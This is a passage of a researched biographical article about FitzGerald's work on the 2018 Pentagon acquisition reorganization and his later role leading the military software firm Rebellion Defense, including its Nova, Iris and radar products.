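Shanahan signed the order for the split on 31 January. It covered 98 offices and agencies, according to Inside Defense. The Department of Defense's *Implementation Guidance for the Establishment of the Office of the Under Secretary* (2018) shows that most of the hard decisions were still to come. The existing research staff went to R&E, and almost everyone else went to A&S. Eleven offices, including those for pricing, industrial policy and international cooperation, moved to A&S temporarily and had to serve both under secretaries. Shanahan wanted a detailed plan for people, money and powers by June, or later if the Senate was slow to confirm a head of R&E.

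The order also put FitzGerald's office inside A&S, as the hub for setting up that organization. This role was narrower than in Lord's announcement, which had described him as leading the whole reorganization of AT&L. It also meant that he worked for one of the two officials who would receive the functions he was sorting.

On 27 March FitzGerald explained the work to a group of technology contractors in Washington. Cronk (2018), in *DoD Restructures its Acquisition, Technology, Logistics Organization*, reported the talk, in which he described four changes:

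- **Milestone decisions:** AT&L had traditionally decided whether a weapons program could move to its next stage. The military services would now do this.
- **Rapid prototyping and fielding:** the department could use a new "tier" of acquisition to build and deliver some equipment faster.
- **Data:** officials would collect figures on how well the buying system worked and on groups of related military capabilities.
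- **Sustainment:** maintenance and upgrades made up 70 percent of costs, so the people responsible for them should influence a design from the start.

Congress had created the first two in the NDAA for fiscal year 2016, two years before FitzGerald joined the Pentagon. The other two were closer to a program of his own office, though Kendall had also argued for considering maintenance early.

FitzGerald said that the effort was not about an organization chart. *Future Foundry* had also warned against treating the Pentagon's technology problem as one of organization. According to the August plan, the department had to change its processes, incentives, staff and regulations as well as its structure. But his job was to produce a new organization, and most of what he could finish in a year was deciding who reported to whom.

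Shanahan approved the final structure on 13 July 2018. Defense News' *Revealed the new structure for the Pentagon's tech and acquisition offices* (2018) describes how it divided the main functions. R&E got DARPA, DIUx, the Missile Defense Agency and manufacturing technology, along with specialists in fields such as machine learning, hypersonics and quantum science. A&S kept most of AT&L's legal powers, along with international cooperation and industrial policy. The chart no longer included an assistant secretary for energy and bases, whose three offices moved under the official in charge of sustainment.

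Much of this was already in the August 2017 plan, so FitzGerald's influence is most likely to be found in what changed after it. The industrial policy office, for example, now reported directly to Lord's deputy instead of to an assistant secretary, and it absorbed the office for small businesses. The industrial base had been FitzGerald's subject in the Senate. His own office became a permanent part of A&S under the name Strategy, Data and Design. But Lord, Shanahan and Michael Griffin, the new head of R&E, all had a say in the changes, and no public record shows which ones FitzGerald proposed.

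He had told the contractors in March that the reorganization would take two years, but he left for Lupa in January 2019, about one year into his five-year term. The two offices still had no charters, the documents that define an office's responsibilities and powers. Officials had expected to complete them that month. They issued the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5135.02* (2020), for A&S, and *DoDD 5137.02* (2020), for R&E, on 15 July 2020, eighteen months late.

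### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the fullest independent account of the results, *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2019), five months after FitzGerald left. Its auditors judged it too early to say whether the split had achieved its goals, but they could check which changes the Pentagon had made.

The transfer of milestone decisions was the clearest change. By March 2019 the services made these decisions for 80 of the 89 major weapons programs, while the secretary's office kept nine, including the F-35 fighter and the Columbia-class submarine. The figure of 80 overstates the change. Only six of these programs had started since the new law took effect, and the secretary's office handed over about 20 older ones after a review. AT&L had typically passed programs to the services once they reached production, so many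 of the remaining 50 or more had probably moved without any reform.

On the day of the split, R&E had 103 authorized positions and A&S had 413. A year later R&E had 148 and A&S had 299, but about 30 percent of R&E's positions and 8 percent of A&S's were vacant.

Berteau's prediction came partly true. Officials argued over who should assess the technical risks of new weapons, and the dispute went up to the deputy secretary, as it had in the 1980s. But the main quarrel was between the secretary's office and the military services, which complained that the secretary's staff were inventing new reviews and slowing programs that Congress had wanted to speed up. Griffin complained separately that the law made him responsible for allocating research money, but he did not control the budget, so in practice the services set their own priorities.

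Middle-tier acquisition, the fast new route that FitzGerald had described, was popular. One version gives a service up to five years to produce a working prototype. The other is for proven technology and requires the service to start production within six months and finish delivery within five years. Both are exempt from most of the usual rules. By March 2019 the services had started 35 unclassified programs this way, 24 of them in the Air Force. About half were big enough to count as major programs under the normal system.

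The law had required guidance on this route by May 2016, but the services rejected several drafts as too burdensome. In April 2018, while FitzGerald was at the Pentagon, Lord issued broad interim rules and let each service fill in the details. GAO reviewed nine of the resulting programs. When they began, only one had an approved acquisition strategy, only one had an independent check of its cost estimate, and four had assessed the risks to both their technology and their schedule. The auditors chose the nine for variety, and they are too few to represent all 35 programs. Still, they included some very expensive projects, and the missing documents would have shown whether a program could realistically finish in five years.

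FitzGerald had promised a data-driven approach a year earlier, but A&S was still trying to hire analysts, and officials had not decided how to judge whether the reforms were working, what figures they would need or who would do the assessment. Without those figures, neither he nor his critics could prove much about the reorganization.

In its 2019 review of weapons programs, GAO found that cost performance had worsened during the restructuring. Many of those programs had begun long before the split, so the reformers were not necessarily to blame. Costs were now also growing in programs started after the 2010 reforms, which Kendall had defended. In a later report GAO wrote that considerable work remained and that the Pentagon's ability to deliver weapons quickly was still in question.

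### Acquisition pathways and the four segments

In January 2020, a year after FitzGerald left, the Pentagon rewrote its main buying rules as the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, which gives program managers six acquisition pathways: urgent needs, middle-tier programs, major weapons, software, business systems, and services. GlobalSpec, a catalog of technical standards, lists Shanahan's July 2018 memo as part of the legal authority for the new rules. The reorganization therefore provided some of the pathways' legal basis, but this does not show that FitzGerald designed them.

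Like *Future Foundry*, the framework is based on the idea that different products should be bought in different ways, but its pathways don't match the report's four segments. They depend mostly on what the Pentagon is buying and how soon it needs it. An aircraft carrier, from the first segment, clearly belongs on the major weapons pathway. Armored vehicles, from the second, could go on either that pathway or the middle tier, where the Army began its next combat vehicle. Adapted commercial technology, the report's main focus, has no pathway of its own, though the middle tier and the software pathway both suit parts of it. Ordinary commercial products such as phones also have no pathway of their own.

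The dates are another reason not to give FitzGerald much credit. Congress ordered the middle tier in 2015, a year before *Future Foundry*. Kendall had also already rejected a "one size fits all" approach to buying in his own reforms. The diagram in the August 2017 plan is the only documented case of the Pentagon borrowing from the report, and it illustrated a route Congress had already authorized.

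FitzGerald's interest in data continued in the Department of Defense's *Data Transparency to Enable Acquisition Pathways* (2020), in which A&S told the department that flexible pathways required more openness about how programs were doing. GAO had asked for something similar the year before.

### The reforms of November 2025 and January 2026

Both offices that replaced AT&L still exist. A&S issued the latest overhaul of the buying system in November 2025, in the *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon. The pathways also remain, but the department wants people to use them differently. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already made the software pathway the preferred one for all software development in March 2025. In the new strategy, the department promises to cut the paperwork for middle-tier programs and to look first for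 products already on the commercial market.

The strategy also creates portfolio acquisition executives. Each runs a group of related programs, with a staff of specialists and the power to move money between projects or drop a feature that is causing delay. This could help with a problem GAO had complained about for years, that nobody clearly managed the Pentagon's weapons as a whole. On the middle tier, though, the department is moving away from GAO's advice. GAO had wanted officials to see more information before approving a program, while the strategy aims to reduce reporting.

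R&E gained power in January 2026. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Hegseth made its head, Emil Michael, the department's only chief technology officer and put him in charge of six organizations, including DARPA, the Strategic Capabilities Office and the Defense Innovation Unit, as DIUx is now called. Mike Brown, a former director of that unit, said the Pentagon had let "1,000 flowers bloom" until the result was confusing. Hegseth's order assigns the unit to bring in commercial technology, while DARPA concentrates on technology that only the military needs.

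## Investor and chief executive of a military software company

When FitzGerald left the Pentagon in January 2019, he became a partner at Lupa Systems, the investment firm of James Murdoch, who had sat on the Future Foundry task force. FitzGerald led the firm's investments in technology with what Stevens called "broadly defined security implications". His best-known investment is Rebellion Defense, a start-up that makes software for the military. FitzGerald, who had spent years advising the Pentagon on how to buy from such companies, later became Rebellion's chief executive.

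In March 2019 he also returned to CNAS part-time as an adjunct senior fellow in its defense program, to contribute to research, mentor junior staff and advise on policy. The main result was *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base*, which he wrote with Daniel Kliman, Kristine Lee and Joshua Fitt. It argued that the United States should work with its allies on new technology in its competition with China. He had taken up a related theme in *Creative Disruption*, which urged the Pentagon to look to foreign suppliers. He also took part in an online discussion of defense innovation with CNAS co-founder Michèle Flournoy. CNAS's biography of him now calls him a former fellow.

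### What Rebellion set out to do

Chris Lynch, Nicole Camarillo and Oliver Lewis founded Rebellion in July 2019, according to Built In's *Rebellion Defense*, a company profile on a jobs website. It had offices in Washington, Seattle and London, and planned to serve the United States, Britain and their allies. Lynch, an entrepreneur, had set up the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the Pentagon. Lewis had worked for the British defense ministry. Plexal's *Inside the rise of Rebellion Defence, the British-American defence and security unicorn* reports that Lewis thought traditional contractors could not keep up with technology, a point FitzGerald had been making since 2014.

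The founders at first described the problem more clearly than the product. When a Defense One interviewer asked about the company's product lines in 2019, Lynch named artificial intelligence, machine learning and computer vision, and talked about processing very large amounts of information. His vagueness is understandable, since the company was only about two months old. Rebellion later made larger promises. According to Vox's *Inside the chaos at Washington’s most connected military tech startup* (2022), it said its tools could sort through large amounts of sensitive data to help officials make decisions, and that it would eventually build software able to make battlefield decisions itself.

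The company's early backers included Venrock, Kleiner Perkins, Lupa and Innovation Endeavors, the fund of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A later round raised $150 million and valued the company at $1 billion, as ExecutiveBiz's *AI Startup Rebellion Defense Brings in $150M* reported. Lupa invested again, and Nick Sinai, a former U.S. deputy chief technology officer and an adviser to one of the lead investors, joined the board.

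FitzGerald was involved with Rebellion from its first year. The company's biography calls him an early investor and "board participant", but doesn't specify whether he invested his own money or only Lupa's. It also shows that he remained a Lupa partner after he became chief executive.

### The restructuring of 2023

By the end of 2022, Vox had reported that Rebellion was falling short of its aims, three and a half years after its founding. The reporter, Jonathan Guyer, discussed the story on a Lawfare podcast, *The Dangerous Mess at a Defense Tech Startup* (Patja, McBrien and Guyer, 2022). Its introduction said Rebellion was beginning to look less like Apple and more like Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. That comparison is harsher than what came out the next year, which was mostly about weak sales.

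The fullest account of 2023 is a press investigation that two websites summarized. According to *Military AI Startup Rebellion Defense*, Lynch told staff in Washington in March that the company would not get a large government contract it had counted on. About 90 people lost their jobs, many of them recent hires. By September Lynch had left and the British operation had closed. The second summary, Best of AI's *How Rebellion Defense, the $1 billion military AI startup hyped by Silicon*, adds that few customers had adopted Nova, the main product, and that many of the company's government contracts were free trials the agencies did not continue.

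Rebellion's spokesperson, Gia DeHart, replied that the government had not awarded the contract to anyone, and called this an example of the difficulties start-ups have in selling to the Pentagon. FitzGerald had told the Senate much the same in 2015. The delay explains part of what happened, but not why Rebellion hired as if the money were coming when it knew how slowly the Pentagon buys, or why agencies dropped a product they had been using for free.

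FitzGerald became executive chair in May 2023, during this period. Barry Sowerwine ran the company as interim chief executive after Lynch. On 18 December Rebellion Defense (2023) announced that FitzGerald would replace Sowerwine on 1 January 2024, after a search and a unanimous board decision. The announcement credits Sowerwine with a "strategic restructuring" and a 50 percent rise in annual revenue. It does not mention the layoffs, the missing contract or the closure in Britain. Demarest, a military technology reporter, wrote that a spokesperson expected FitzGerald's history with the company to make the transition smooth.

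The sources differ on what grew by 50 percent. In the Best of AI summary, it was annual contract value (what the signed contracts are worth per year), while in the announcement it was revenue. The two can differ a good deal. Neither account gives the starting amount, which was probably small if many of the earlier contracts were free trials. An anonymous investor said that Rebellion had enough money for "multiple years" at its new size.

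FitzGerald therefore took over a smaller company that had time to find customers. He was an insider who had taken part in its board's work for four years while the problems built up. There is no public record of what he advised in those years or who decided on the cuts.

### Nova and the Air Force's cloud

Nova imitates cyberattacks by running real attackers' techniques against a customer's network, then shows the customer which ones worked. Organizations that chose it in 2023 included the Army office that buys tactical communications equipment and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons. Rebellion didn't disclose what they paid. Nova also received a Pentagon authorization to work with the most sensitive category of unclassified data, according to Defense and Munitions' *Rebellion Nova earns Impact Level 5 Provisional Authorization*. The authorization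 let more military offices install the product quickly.

In April 2024 the company won a subcontract to use Nova on Cloud One, the Air Force's shared platform for running software on commercial cloud services. According to Rebellion Defense (2024), Nova would test a web application repeatedly while programmers were still writing it, so they could fix the weaknesses it found. The results would then help officials decide whether the application was safe enough to use. The older method was to inspect and approve software once, though both the software and the attackers would soon change.

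Automatic tests reveal problems early, even when people would rather not hear about them, which addresses a small part of FitzGerald's 2016 complaint about Pentagon programs that fail late. However, someone still has to act on the results, and Rebellion did not say how many applications it tested or how many flaws it found.

### Project Overmatch

Project Overmatch is the Navy's part of a Pentagon plan to link the sensors, databases and commanders of all the military services. The Navy requested $192 million for it in fiscal year 2024 and says little about it in public, according to *Rebellion to supply software for Navy's secretive Project Overmatch* (Demarest, 2024). An aircraft carrier and its escorts had tried out parts of it off California the year before.

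Rebellion joined in February 2024. Its engineers were to spend six months writing custom software and looking for places where automation could speed up data handling. The company called this a partnership with the Navy, but Defense and Munitions shows that it was a subcontractor to Fuse, an engineering and design firm that held the main contract. Rebellion's job was to demonstrate what might be possible, which is useful work for a small company trying to get known but much less than supplying the network itself.

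### Iris

Iris is the product closest to what the founders promised. It uses data from a ship's existing sensors to help sailors spot objects, track them, predict where they will go and assign weapons to them. In Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025), FitzGerald gave examples of what Iris could flag. One was an aircraft that identifies itself as an airliner but is much smaller than one and moving very slowly, so it may be an armed drone. Others were a ship moving at 95 percent or more of its top speed and a supposed oil tanker going faster than any tanker ever has. Sailors can miss such things because they are watching so much else.

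Brent Sadler, a naval specialist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Defense One that in peacetime, software of this kind could pick out the few boats worth watching from a group of 200 fishing boats. In war, the same predictions would help a crew confirm that it had the right target and work out where to aim.

The Navy awarded the first contract in March 2024, for two prototype phases and a production phase. In April 2025 it extended the work by 14 months, for an undisclosed sum, so that Rebellion could fit Iris to the Navy's main combat systems and put it on two ships. FitzGerald expected tests at sea in 2026, but a Navy official confirmed only that the service was "pursuing testing plans". The extension is the best evidence that a customer valued something Rebellion had made, because the Navy agreed to pay for more after seeing the first phase. It does not show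 that Iris works on a ship, let alone in combat, and no results from the planned tests are public.

FitzGerald also tried to make the software easier to buy. In March 2024 Rebellion joined the General Services Administration's list of approved suppliers, from which any federal agency can order. Approval took 41 days, which the company called unprecedented, and FitzGerald used the occasion to criticize red tape. In February 2025 Iris became available on Tradewinds, a Pentagon marketplace for artificial intelligence products that have already been through a competitive assessment. These listings remove months of paperwork but don't guarantee that an agency will want the product or have money for it.

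### "Practical and responsible AI"

FitzGerald said in the Overmatch announcement that it showed Rebellion's commitment to "practical and responsible AI", but he did not define the phrase there. He also called for "secure and trusted human-machine teaming", and his later remarks about Iris give a fair idea of what he meant. The software does a narrow job on equipment the Navy already has, and it flags something odd for a person to judge. He said of the speeding tanker that "humans should be looking at that".

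In its published values, Rebellion Defense similarly says that its systems should enhance human decisions, not replace them. InfluenceWatch, an advocacy website, reports that the company also claimed to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for artificial intelligence. This position is more modest than the one Vox described in 2022, when the company looked forward to software that would make battlefield decisions.

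The examples support "practical" better than "responsible". A sailor can easily check whether a tanker is going too fast, and will probably see why the software raised the alarm, but it is harder to check what the software leaves out. If Iris picks five boats out of 200, the crew has less reason to look at the other 195 and may not notice a mistake there, even though a human makes every final decision. False alarms are also dangerous, especially when the same program helps to assign weapons. To judge these risks, an outsider would need to know how often Iris misses threats, how often it flags harmless ships and planes, and how crews behave when it is wrong. Rebellion makes promises about human control in its announcements but gives no such figures there.

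### From software to radar

In December 2025 Rebellion began describing its team as a "newly-formed alliance" of defense veterans, engineers and academics building a complete system for detecting threats. The company's defense page lists Argus, a small handheld radar meant to detect many kinds of threat at long range. It also lists Prism, which combines more than 40 feeds from radars, cameras, ships' identification signals and other sources into a single track for each object, and Iris, the screen on which an operator sees the result. The page does not list Nova.

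The company had moved from software into hardware, and from cybersecurity toward drone defense. The move has a commercial logic. As the company points out, many older radars cannot detect small drones, and a company that makes the sensor doesn't have to wait for someone else's data. The use of swappable parts also resembles the optionality strategy. But radars are expensive to develop and build, and Washingtonian's *Meet DC’s 2026 Leading Defense Tech Innovators* (2026) asks whether start-ups can manufacture weapons at scale. Rebellion says Argus costs a fraction of what other radars do, but it gives no price and names no customer for Argus or Prism.

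FitzGerald was probably still in charge when this change began. A January 2026 copy of Rebellion Defense's *Our Team* lists him as chief executive, although the text may be older than the copy. No later record confirms that he holds the post at the end of 2026 or names a successor. "Newly-formed alliance" could refer to a merger or only to new staff, and there is no public report of a merger or sale. The company's finances are also hard to judge, since it is private and its last published growth figure dates from 2023.

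### Moving between government and industry

Tony Ierardi, Rebellion's chief operating officer, also came from government. As a three-star general, he oversaw future military requirements for the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers. He left active duty in August 2019 and joined Rebellion that December. Washingtonian raises the question of how the government should handle possible conflicts of interest when former officials and politically connected investors join start-ups that want federal contracts.

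People worry that defense officials will favor a company they hope to join, or use their contacts to win business after they leave. FitzGerald could not have steered a contract to Rebellion while at the Pentagon, because he left six months before the company existed. The Navy bought Iris through other transaction authority, which frees the Pentagon from many of its normal purchasing rules. Speaking of such agreements in general, an expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they cut red tape but are also "the perfect way to facilitate sweetheart deals". Rebellion says it won the Iris contract in a competition, and no published evidence suggests that FitzGerald's connections decided it.

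Section 207 of the federal criminal code permanently bars former officials from representing someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they personally took a substantial part. For two years, they also may not do so on specific matters that were under their responsibility in their last year of service. Senior officials must wait a year before lobbying their old department for someone else. It is unclear whether FitzGerald was senior enough for this last rule to apply, but the one-year and two-year limits would have expired by January 2021, three years before he became chief executive. The law did not stop him from investing in a military supplier, because it restricts what people do for an employer or client. It also does not usually cover general policy, which he mostly worked on.

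The case for such moves is that selling to the Pentagon requires knowledge that few engineers have. Someone who has worked inside the system can explain what an office needs, which kind of contract suits it and when its money will arrive. Rebellion's quick route onto the government's supplier lists supports this argument, but its troubles in 2023 count against both the argument and the idea that connections are enough. The company had a founder from the Pentagon, a retired general and some of the best-connected investors in the country, yet it misjudged when, or whether, its biggest customer would buy.
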